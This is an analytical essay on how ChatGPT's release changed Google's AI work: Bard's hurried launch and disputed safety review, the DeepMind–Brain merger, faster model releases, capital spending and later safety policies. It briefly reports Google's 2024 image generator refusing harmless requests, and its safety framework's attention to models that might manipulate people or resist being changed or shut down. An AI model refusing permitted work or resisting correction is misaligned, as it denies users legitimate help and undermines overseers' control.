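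Reid's answer deals with the quality of Bard's replies, not with why Google announced a product that almost nobody could use the day before its competitor's event. She also had a reason to resist the word. Google was defending itself against the suggestion that it had held back its chatbot to protect a monopoly, and admitting that a competitor had made it hurry could have helped the government. Search Engine Land's editor wrote scornfully about her testimony, but his argument rests on dates that anyone can check. The dates do not prove what Google's executives were thinking, and Google may have planned some AI news for that week anyway, since it was holding its own event on 8 February. Still, it is hard to believe that Google chose 6 February by coincidence.

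Microsoft was working towards an AI chatbot before ChatGPT came out. According to the *New York Times*, Microsoft staff raised concerns about the technology behind a planned chatbot in the spring of 2022, about ten months before Bard's launch. That summer Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that OpenAI's newest model was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI. If OpenAI had kept supplying Microsoft but had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google might well have faced a new Bing some time in 2023 and reacted to that.

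### Testing and approval

Tens of thousands of Google employees tested Bard, so the company is unlikely to have missed its common faults. The complaint in the press was mostly about approval, meaning how Google's managers handled the faults that testers had found.

Employees who tested Bard found many problems, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard often got simple facts wrong.

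In December, Gennai, an official in charge of review, had told the group that upholds Google's AI principles that it might need to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored its products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for the public. Products still had to score 100% on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough, where the group might otherwise have aimed for 99%. Bloomberg's sources also said that leaders expected the public to forgive faults in a product that Google called an experiment. It is not clear whether Google applied the lower fairness figure to Bard.

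Google also set up a faster route for reviewing AI projects, which the *New York Times* called a "green lane". Newton asked Pichai whether safety checks still applied. Pichai replied that a large company creates bottlenecks when many of its parts move at once, and that Google was removing bureaucracy while its commitment to privacy and safety was "unwavering". A company can speed up reviews without making them less safe, for example by cutting the time a form waits on someone's desk. But Pichai gave no example of a step that Google had removed, so outsiders could not tell whether it was cutting delays or safety checks.

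The most serious claim is that Gennai altered an evaluation of Bard that two of her reviewers submitted in March, shortly before the launch. Two people told the *New York Times* that the reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources likewise said that she overruled an evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

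Gennai disputed this. She told the *New York Times* that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She also said she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they had approved a limited launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

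Both sides accept that reviewers evaluated Bard, that Gennai changed their document, and that Google went ahead with the launch. They disagree about whether her changes made the risks look smaller or larger, and only comparing the two versions could settle that. Gennai did not deny that the reviewers had wanted to stop the launch, but she argued that the decision was not theirs to make.

In reply to the claim that objections had been overruled, Google later said that no responsible team had advised against the launch. This can be literally true even if the newspapers are right. According to Gennai, the reviewers of an experiment had no say in whether it went ahead, so the two who objected would not count as responsible for the decision. And if she removed their recommendation, the executives who made the decision would not have found it in the document.

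Bloomberg also reported that some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, saw positive changes in the code red. Another former employee said engineers had previously found it hard to get any access to Google's most advanced models. Several of the harshest critics the two newspapers named had left Google after disputes with it, so they have both inside knowledge and a grievance.

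Some of these weaknesses predate ChatGPT. Google pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in December 2020 and February 2021, after blocking a paper in which they warned about large language models. In January 2022 it refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper arguing that the largest models were more vulnerable to attack and put private data at risk. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary in April 2023, and Bloomberg did not suggest that this was new.

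Google's reviewers were therefore fairly weak before ChatGPT too, yet Google had kept Meena and LaMDA from the public. Most likely, the caution came largely from senior executives, who agreed with the reviewers about chatbots at the time, and the reviewers lost the argument once the executives changed their minds. But some employees blamed Google's public commitment to ethics for its slowness, so the reviewers may have had more influence than this suggests.

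### What Google still held back

Google still put limits on Bard in March 2023. It opened the chatbot to only some users, called it an experiment, and kept it separate from the search engine, with a "Google It" button under the text box for people who wanted to check an answer. Pichai warned staff that "things will go wrong". *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) reported his warning alongside a Bard response calling for the government to break up Google.

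The limits may have prevented some disturbing behaviour. An Associated Press reporter who tried Bard just after the launch found it tamer than Bing's chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology, according to Fortune (2023). Bing's chatbot had compared one reporter to Hitler and tried to persuade another to leave his wife, but Bard showed the AP reporter no such behaviour.

It is harder to say that Google kept to its earlier standard on accuracy. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified at the antitrust trial that before ChatGPT the company had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to release such technology because of concerns about factuality and toxicity, according to Fortune. Bard still had obvious trouble with facts when it opened, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Either the limits and disclaimers made up for that, or Google had come to accept more errors.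 The second seems more likely, because Google could have released a general chatbot with disclaimers in 2022 but chose the narrow demos of the AI Test Kitchen instead. Bard answered questions about almost anything, and Google opened it 43 days after announcing it, compared with about three months for the Test Kitchen.

Google also ran Bard on a small version of LaMDA, although it had much more capable models. Pichai told Newton and Roose that this was like entering "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars, and that he did not want to release a more capable model until Google was sure it could handle one. He said Google could have released some of its products earlier.

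This is some evidence of restraint, but Google's own tests of LaMDA had shown that a smaller model is not clearly safer. A small model also costs less to run, which would help a company that did not know how many people would use it, and Pichai called the model "lightweight and efficient". In the same interview, about ten days after Bard opened, he said Google would soon move Bard to PaLM, its much larger model, perhaps by the time the episode came out.

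## Did ChatGPT cause the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind?

Google announced the merger of its two main AI research groups on 20 April 2023, 141 days after ChatGPT came out and 30 days after Bard opened to the public. ChatGPT very probably explains why Google merged the groups that spring, but it is a weaker explanation of why Google chose to merge them at all. The two groups had been using scarce chips and researchers on separate models of the same kind since at least early 2022, and one executive says he raised this with Pichai months before ChatGPT appeared.

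### Two groups with different aims

Jeff Dean, who joined Google in 1999 and helped build its early search engine, co-founded Google Brain in 2011, according to Fortune (2024). Demis Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Dean helped inspect DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. He sat through a day of talks in London and then asked to look at the code.

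The groups stayed apart after the purchase, with Brain in Google Research and DeepMind a separate company under Alphabet. In June 2025 Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the two were "run very differently". Brain's researchers had started many projects themselves, which led to important discoveries, while DeepMind pursued its own plan for building AGI. Pichai compared the merger to combining Stanford and MIT into one department.

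Their best-known results reflect this difference. Google's researchers in California produced the transformer and TensorFlow, a toolkit that other people could use to build models. DeepMind produced AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Alba and Love's *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023), people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products. SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) noted that relations between the groups had reportedly been poor for some years.

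By 2022 their work overlapped. Google Research had LaMDA and PaLM. DeepMind had a language model called Chinchilla, a model called Flamingo that answered questions about pictures, and its own chatbot, Sparrow. So Google had two unreleased chatbots from groups that were not really working together.

Training similar models in two separate groups took a lot of computing power. Training LaMDA had taken about 59,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day). If two groups each train a model of that size, the company uses about 118,000 chip-days and gets two similar models instead of one much larger one. Google's own experiments had shown that larger models predict text better.

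Brain also divided its computing power internally through quotas. In February 2026, an interviewer on the technology podcast Latent Space asked Dean about the view of a former OpenAI vice president who had later worked at Google. The former vice president thought OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one project, while everyone at Google had a quota. Dean said he somewhat agreed.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

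DeepMind's founders had wanted more independence from Google because they did not think a single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. One of their ideas was to adopt a legal structure used by non-profit groups. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this in May 2021, citing people who knew of the plans, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes part of the article.

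The attempt failed. On a video call in April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over. He also said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, and that most of the board's members would be senior Google executives.

DeepMind's founders shared the worry about control by one company that had motivated OpenAI's founders, but Google did not give way to it.

ChatGPT cannot have influenced that outcome, because the talks ended 19 months before its release. But Google's refusal to let DeepMind go was a much smaller step than merging it with another group, and DeepMind kept its own chief executive and models for the next two years.

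### Evidence that the idea was older than ChatGPT

James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, told WIRED that months before ChatGPT's release he had urged Pichai to have the two groups work together. If he remembers this correctly, at least one person close to Pichai wanted change for reasons other than ChatGPT.

Manyika's account comes from a WIRED report of March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. By then Google's joint model, Gemini, was a success, and an executive may like to be remembered as having seen the need for it early. He also recalled advice that the groups should cooperate, which Google could have followed without merging them. Google had not visibly acted on that advice when ChatGPT came out.

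Some evidence from the time of the merger supports Manyika's account. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, his April note to staff, Hassabis (2023) wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been working to coordinate their efforts "over recent months". This confirms that Manyika was involved, but "recent months" could easily mean the months since December 2022.

Dean similarly told Latent Space that he once wrote a one-page memo saying Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources". He argued that Google's computing power, best people and best ideas were spread over separate projects, and that it should train a single model that could handle text, pictures and other kinds of data from the start. He called this the origin of Gemini. He repeated the story in a conversation with colleagues, which appears in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* (2026),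 but there he said the memo was half a page long.

Dean did not say in either interview when he wrote the memo. His examples of the duplicated work included Chinchilla and Flamingo, which DeepMind published in the spring of 2022, so the memo is probably not older than that. He also said he had been helping to steer PaLM 2, which Google announced in May 2023, before he eventually concluded that the split was silly. That suggests late 2022 or early 2023, so he could have written the memo before or after ChatGPT's release. Dean said Google should probably publish it, and a dated copy would be better evidence than anything the executives have said since.

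Koray Kavukcuoglu, who led research at DeepMind, gave a more general reason in the same conversation. He said that AI research was more academic ten years earlier, and how a company organized its teams mattered less than how well they explored, but that a very large model needs many researchers working together on one project. This reason would apply to any company training such models, whatever its competitors did. It already applied to Google in early 2022, since PaLM was a very large project by then.

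Noam Shazeer also argued in that conversation for pooling people and chips, but he was running Character.AI when the groups merged, so he did not witness the decision.

### Evidence that Google was reacting

Gemini seems to have started after ChatGPT. Oriol Vinyals, later one of its leaders, believed work began in early 2023, and WIRED reported that executives took the plan for a joint model to the company's board after ChatGPT's release. By March, according to SiliconANGLE, the press was reporting that the two groups were working together on a model to compete with GPT-4. Dean chose the name Gemini, Latin for "twins", partly because the two organisations were coming together.

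The joint model therefore came before the merger. By April the groups were already cooperating on their most important project, and the merger gave that project a permanent organisation with one person in charge.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | Hassabis tells staff that DeepMind's negotiations for more independence are over |
| Spring 2022 | DeepMind publishes Chinchilla and Flamingo, and Google publishes PaLM |
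| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Early 2023 | Work on Gemini begins |
| February 2023 | Alphabet announces that it will no longer count DeepMind among its "Other Bets" |
| March 2023 | The press reports that the two groups are building a model together |
| 20 April 2023 | Google announces the merger |

The official reason for the merger was speed. Pichai wrote in *Google DeepMind*, his joint announcement with Hassabis, that AI was progressing faster than ever and that combining the groups would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis told his staff that they needed to work faster and make decisions more simply.

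Neither of them mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT. Both said the new unit would build AI safely and responsibly, but neither explained how merging the two groups would make its AI safer. Pichai had good reason not to name a competitor in public, so the posts are evidence that Google wanted to move faster, but only indirect evidence of why.

Two years later, Pichai told Fridman that the merger was a very important decision "to meet the moment", and that people had felt the pressure because things were moving so fast. He didn't name ChatGPT in this answer either, but it is hard to think of another event that would have made early 2023 "the moment" for Google. He also said that Google had combined the groups patiently so that the result would work in the long term.

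Some details of the merger seem to have been undecided when Hassabis wrote his note. Google was setting up a scientific board to oversee the unit's research, and Hassabis said he and four colleagues would settle its membership in the coming days. He expected staff to have many questions about what the unit would look like. This is only weak evidence of haste, since companies often keep a reorganization secret from the people they will later need to consult.

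Journalists have mostly treated the merger as a response to OpenAI. Alba and Love called it Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, listed it among the changes at Google since ChatGPT. A Reuters report in NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role* (August 2026) said it came after ChatGPT had caught Google "off guard". None of the three articles cites a person or document for the link, and the journalists seem to have inferred it from the order of events.

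In its February 2023 earnings report, Alphabet announced that it would move DeepMind's costs from "Other Bets", its category for businesses with less immediate impact, to its corporate costs. Alphabet said the change reflected how its other businesses were using DeepMind's technology. Companies usually prepare changes like this in advance, so Alphabet may have started integrating DeepMind more closely before ChatGPT's release. It could also have decided on the change in December or January, after the code red.

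### Who would lead it

The new group could have only one head, which might well have been an obstacle because Dean and Hassabis were Google's two leading figures in AI. Pichai told Fridman that Dean wanted to return to scientific work because management was taking too much of his time, and that this made Hassabis the natural choice.

Google's announcement called Dean's new post, chief scientist of both Google Research and Google DeepMind, an "elevated role". Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both accounts could be true, though Pichai had an obvious reason to present the change as Dean's own wish. If Dean did want the change, then part of what made the merger possible in 2023 was unrelated to OpenAI.

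### What the merger changed

People from DeepMind held the most senior research posts in the new unit. Hassabis became its chief executive, and Zoubin Ghahramani of Brain joined the research leadership, reporting to Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind. Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, which kept working on subjects such as algorithms, privacy, quantum computing and health.

The merged group's main project was a series of "multimodal" models, which work with several kinds of data, such as text and pictures. Pichai announced that Dean would help lead the project. Dean later said that one definitive model was better than five separate ones.

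The effect on specialized work was slower. Google first attempted the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with a system that translated them into a formal language for proofs and a separate model for geometry. A year later it used a general model close to the public version of Gemini, with somewhat more computing time for each answer. Latent Space's interviewer dated the specialized systems to 2024, more than a year after the merger, so Google had not stopped all its other work in April 2023.

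Pooling chips was probably the most important change. Dean told Fortune in July 2024 that the company could now "pool the compute" for one large effort like Gemini. Pichai also set up a team from different parts of the company to expand Google's computing power. In April 2024 Google moved more of its model-building into Google DeepMind. Pichai said in *Building for our AI future* that earlier moves of this kind had helped speed up Gemini, and that a single infrastructure team would allow "smarter compute allocation".

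Under the quotas, Brain's researchers could pursue their own ideas without persuading a central authority that these were the best use of the chips. Pooling chips to train Gemini must have left fewer for some of these projects, unless Google's supply grew fast enough to make up for it. Google has not published how it divided its chips before and after the merger, so outsiders can't tell how much other research lost. Any loss matters because the transformer came out of the more scattered style of research that Google gave up.

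The merger was not easy to carry out. Dean said having large teams in London and California, eight hours apart, made collaboration difficult. Google put its Californian researchers together in one building, which Pichai visited several times a week. He thought this had mattered a great deal.

DeepMind has since lost more of its autonomy. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president. On the same day Dean, Vinyals and two other senior researchers left to start a company. In *Google’s Mind Is Now Less Deep*, Siegler pointed out that nobody would replace Hassabis as chief executive and concluded that DeepMind would have less autonomy within Google. Siegler used to work at Google's venture fund but says he has no inside information, so this is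 an informed guess. The merger has outlasted the leadership of the people who made it, which suggests that it was more than an emergency measure.

### Limits on publishing

Google also became less open about its research, but the merger did not cause this, at least at first. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2023 that Dean had told research staff at a meeting in February, two months before the merger, that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. According to people who knew of the meeting, Dean said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

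The policy is more clearly a reaction than the merger is, because Dean reportedly gave the competitor as the reason for it. He was also speaking to his own staff, who would have to follow it, not to the public. The account is still second-hand.

Google had controlled what its researchers published before, as when it blocked papers on the dangers of large language models, but those papers could embarrass the company. The new rule applied to work that might help competitors, which covered much more of what its AI researchers did. Albergotti noted that when Google's researchers published the transformer, the company had encouraged them to share their discoveries with the world.

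The merged group kept such restrictions. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers and was waiting six months to release those it considered strategic. Without OpenAI's success, Google would probably have kept publishing freely for longer. But any company that starts to earn money from its research has a reason to protect it, and Google would have had that reason whenever it launched its own chatbot.

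### Whether ChatGPT was the cause

ChatGPT was probably not the only cause of the merger. The two groups were duplicating work, which was getting more expensive as models grew, and Manyika says he had already complained to Pichai that they were not cooperating. But nobody has said that Google was planning a 2023 merger before ChatGPT appeared, and Manyika claims only that he had asked for cooperation.

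ChatGPT probably determined the timing of the merger. Google had tolerated the duplication throughout 2022, but within five months of ChatGPT's release it had started a joint model, taken the merger plan to its board and merged the groups. Other pressures were also building, including the cost of training and Dean's wish to leave management, but neither explains such a sudden change as well.

ChatGPT may also have weakened resistance to the merger, though the evidence for this is thinner. DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more independence from Google, and Brain's researchers stood to lose their leader and their quotas. Kavukcuoglu recalled that both organisations acted "with great urgency" and that everyone realized it was the right moment, but the merger had promoted him, and he was speaking in a conversation hosted by a Google employee. Pichai told Fridman that people may disagree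 strongly on big decisions, but at some point he decides and asks them to commit. A visible competitor would have made it easier to ask for that commitment. It is not known who objected to the merger, or how strongly.

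## Has Google released faster since, and is that still a reaction?

Since ChatGPT came out, Google has announced leading models more than twice as often as before. It has also opened them to the public within days or weeks, rather than a year or more later as it once did. But OpenAI and Anthropic sped up too, and by 2026 Google had reasons to hurry that had little to do with ChatGPT.

### Release dates

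The table lists the general language models that Google presented as an advance on its previous best. A model counts as open once members of the public can use it for general purposes, even if they have to pay or join a waiting list. The AI Test Kitchen does not count because its demos were too narrow. The Gemini 4 dates are the dates of posts by Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, including *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

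| Model | Announced | Days since previous model | Open to the public | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meena | 28 January 2020 | | Never | |
| LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | 476 | 21 March 2023, in Bard | 672 days |
| PaLM | 4 April 2022 | 321 | Spring 2023 | About a year |
| PaLM 2 | 10 May 2023 | 401 | Same day | None |
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | 210 | Same day; largest version on 8 February 2024 | None; 64 days for the largest version |
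| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 71 | 9 April 2024 | 54 days |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11 December 2024 | 300 | Same day | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 104 | Same day | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 238 | Same day | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 | Same day | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 223 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 28 | 10 November 2026 | 13 days |

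Before ChatGPT, Google went an average of 399 days between leading models. From PaLM 2 onwards the average is 158 days. These figures leave out the 401 days between PaLM and PaLM 2, because ChatGPT came out during that gap. Including the gap in the later period would raise its average to about six months, still less than half the earlier one. The earlier average is shaky because it comes from only two intervals.

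Google released two more Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, in November 2026 (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026). Counting them would shorten the later average further, but Kavukcuoglu described Neon as a compromise between price and performance, so it was probably not meant to be Google's best model.

The delay between announcement and access changed much more than the number of models did. Google never opened Meena to the public, and LaMDA became available only after 22 months, in a smaller version. Since PaLM 2, the longest delay has been 64 days, and only for the largest version of Gemini 1.0.

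The delays in early 2024 came partly from announcing early. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro one week after it had opened the largest Gemini 1.0 model, but at first only selected developers and businesses could use it. Google had done something similar with Bard. From December 2024 to February 2026, Google opened every leading model on the day it announced it, though it usually labelled the first version experimental or a preview. The 13-day gaps for Gemini 4 were mostly due to the models' skill at finding security flaws in software.

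### Compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

The comparison depends on what counts as a new model. For OpenAI, the figure below counts GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5. For Anthropic, it counts the first release of Claude 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5.

| Company | Period | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | PaLM 2 (May 2023) to Gemini 3 (November 2025) | 185 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 175 days |
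| Anthropic | Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 4.5 (September 2025) | 155 days |

Google comes out slowest, but the differences are too small to mean much. Adding one more model, GPT-4.5, would lower OpenAI's average to 146 days.

OpenAI also released models more slowly before ChatGPT. It published GPT-3 in May 2020 and released ChatGPT two and a half years later, although it improved GPT-3 in the meantime. Even if one of those improvements counts as a new model, OpenAI's average interval between models fell by at least as much as Google's. Anthropic had no public model before 2023, so it has no earlier interval to compare.

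Google did not speed up more than the industry did, at least in the number of models. It changed more in who could use its models, since OpenAI had already let some outside developers use GPT-3 within weeks of publishing it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all moving quickly. If only Google had sped up, the cause would probably be something particular to Google. Instead, the three companies may have been reacting to one another, or something may have affected all of them, such as more investment or better chips. The release dates can't show which explanation is right.

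### Alphabet's spending

Alphabet did not spend much more on property, plant and equipment in the year after ChatGPT. The figures below come from TickerLeague, a website that compiles company filings. PortfolioSavvy's *Payments to Acquire Property, Plant, and Equipment in USD of Alphabet Inc* has matching figures up to 2024.

| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
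| 2019 | $23.5 billion | −6.3% |
| 2020 | $22.3 billion | −5.4% |
| 2021 | $24.6 billion | +10.6% |
| 2022 | $31.5 billion | +27.8% |
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | +2.4% |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | +62.9% |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | +74.1% |
| 2026 (plan) | $195–205 billion | +113% to +124% |

Spending rose by more than a quarter in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only in the last month. It changed little in 2023, then rose sharply in 2024.

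Total spending was flat in 2023, but its mix and pace changed. In February, Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, told investors to expect more spending on computing equipment and less on offices. Quarterly spending rose from $6.3 billion in the first quarter to $11.0 billion in the last. So the increase began about a year after ChatGPT's release, roughly when Google finished the first Gemini model.

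This delay makes sense if Google's emergency response used staff and chips the company already had, because data centres take longer to plan and build.

One competitor's chatbot cannot explain how much Alphabet was spending by 2026. In February it planned to spend up to $185 billion, while analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alphabet plans record spending in race to win AI customers* (2026). TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that Alphabet raised the plan to its current level in July and expects a significant increase in 2027.

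Alphabet has said that it needs this spending to compete with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. But much of it serves cloud customers, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion. One customer is Anthropic, which Alphabet is supplying with up to a million specialized chips. Google also plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). So part of Google's spending now helps one of its strongest competitors, and Google earns money when that competitor does well.

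Investors are no longer pushing Google to spend this much, if they ever were. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, more than the $42.3 billion of cash that its business brought in. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading after the results, although lower profit and slower growth in advertising also contributed. Google has kept its spending plan anyway, whereas a firm that cared only about its next few quarters would probably have cut it.

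ChatGPT may still have affected the spending indirectly, because it helped create demand for the AI that cloud customers now pay for. This effect differs from Google copying a competitor, and would be much harder to reverse.

### The mistakes of 2024

Google made its two best-known mistakes after Bard in products the public was already using. In early February 2024 it added an image generator to its chatbot. Users soon found that it drew German soldiers of 1943 and America's founding fathers as people of various ethnic backgrounds. On 22 February Google stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people. It restored the feature in late August, at first only for paying users.

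Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, wrote in a blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Pichai told staff that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better tests before launches.

Google had overcorrected for the kind of bias that was one of its reasons for withholding Imagen in 2022. A few dozen requests for historical scenes would probably have exposed the fault, and Google seems very unlikely to have released this feature in 2022.

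In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, answers written by a Gemini model, at the top of search results for everyone in the United States. Within days some users had received advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. Elizabeth Reid, by then the head of Google Search, wrote that the advice about rocks came from a satirical article and the advice about glue from a joke on a forum. Google reduced its use of satire and forum posts, and limited the kinds of questions that got an AI answer.

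Google had tested AI answers in search with volunteers for a year before this launch, so the errors do not show that it skipped testing. Reid said that fewer than one in 7 million searches with AI Overviews broke Google's content policies. That figure does not measure how often the answers were wrong, because an answer can be false without breaking policies on things like hateful or dangerous material.

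AI Overviews are better evidence of Google's attitude than Bard, because Google had kept Bard separate from search. In 2024 it put generated answers at the top of its search results and kept them there after a week of ridicule. It has since added AI Mode, which turns search into a conversation and now has more than a billion users. Google seems to have become permanently more tolerant of ordinary mistakes.

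### Late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

AI companies usually describe a new model's tests and known faults in a document called a model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card 22 days later, on 16 April. Outside experts complained that the six-page card contained too little information for anyone to judge the model's risks.

Google's explanation was that the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. Jen Gennai had also used the word "experimental" two years earlier to defend the review of Bard. But Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers and free users within days, and calling it experimental did not change the risks to them.

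The delay was also awkward because Google had joined other AI companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 in committing to be open about how they tested their most advanced models. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking that commitment. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians had a fair point about timing, since people could use the model for 22 days before anyone outside Google could read about its tests. The delay is weaker evidence that the tests themselves were poor.

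Late documentation could hardly have been a problem before ChatGPT. Google published a detailed paper on LaMDA, including its failure rates, more than a year before it opened Bard to the public. Once Google was releasing models on the day it announced them, a delay in documentation meant that people were using an undocumented model.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Over the same period, Google set up a more formal process for handling the most severe risks from its models. Its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do serious damage if Google took no precautions, for example by giving substantial help with a major cyberattack. Google tests its models periodically so that it has a warning before one reaches such a level. It then has to consider stronger security against theft of the model and stronger limits on how people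 can use it.

Google revised the framework in February 2025, adding recommended levels of security and a fuller procedure for deciding whether a model with a critical capability is safe enough to release. In September 2025 it added a capability level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and said more about models that might resist attempts to change them or shut them down.

Google therefore accepts more everyday errors than it did in 2022, but it has also written rules for dangers that it had barely discussed in public before ChatGPT.

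These rules may themselves be a reaction. Anthropic published a similar policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, months before Google. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google also said that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, which leaves it room to relax if others do. Competitors can therefore make Google either more or less careful.

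### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and added it to its search engine the same day. On 1 December Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he was declaring a "code red" to put more resources into ChatGPT. OpenAI would delay other projects, including its plans for advertising. Goldman took these details from a report on the memo in The Information, a technology news site.

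Altman's reason was competition, above all from Google. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in October, up sharply, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT's lead was larger than the difference between these figures, because Google's is monthly and OpenAI's is weekly. Altman had warned staff in an earlier memo to expect "rough vibes."

OpenAI was now doing what Google had done three years before, and under the same name. The evidence that OpenAI was reacting is fairly good, because its chief executive gave his staff both the order and the reason in writing. No outlet has reported a similar message from Pichai.

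But the code red cannot have caused everything that followed. Altman promised in his memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week, and OpenAI must have nearly finished that model before Gemini 3 came out. In an emergency, a company can reassign staff and bring a launch forward, but it can't build a new model in ten days. Google's own code red worked the same way, since Bard ran on a model Google had announced in 2021.

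### How Google fell behind again

Google's lead did not last. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and in May Pichai announced that Gemini 3.5 Pro would follow in June, but it did not. Bloomberg reported in July that weak coding was part of the reason (Southern, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*). By the end of September Google had confirmed that it would not release the model.

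Meanwhile Google kept releasing smaller models. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out in July and was better at coding than its predecessor and cheaper to use. Google also began to talk less about having the best model and more about charging less than its competitors, as The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* noted.

In August the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Google's models ranked eighth among AI laboratories on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests of ability. 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, placed Google behind Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers of open models. This account is second-hand, so the exact rank is somewhat uncertain, but Reuters also reported that the delays had set Google behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

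Google changed the leadership of Google DeepMind in the same month. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) linked the restructuring to the delays and a string of departures. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports that Google had recently lost AI staff to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the news of the changes.

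The dates make the delay look less dramatic. Google released Gemini 4 Argon 223 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, a little less than the 238 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3. Google looked slow in 2026 mostly because it had missed a promised date and its competitors kept releasing better models.

If Bloomberg is right, Google held the missing model back because it was not good enough at coding, so its absence is not a sign of caution about safety. Competition may even have delayed the release. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had set a high standard for coding, and without them a somewhat better Gemini might have been good enough to launch in June. An analyst quoted in Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* estimates that a model like this can cost up to $400 million to train, so Google is unlikely to have dropped it lightly.

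### The restricted release of Gemini 4

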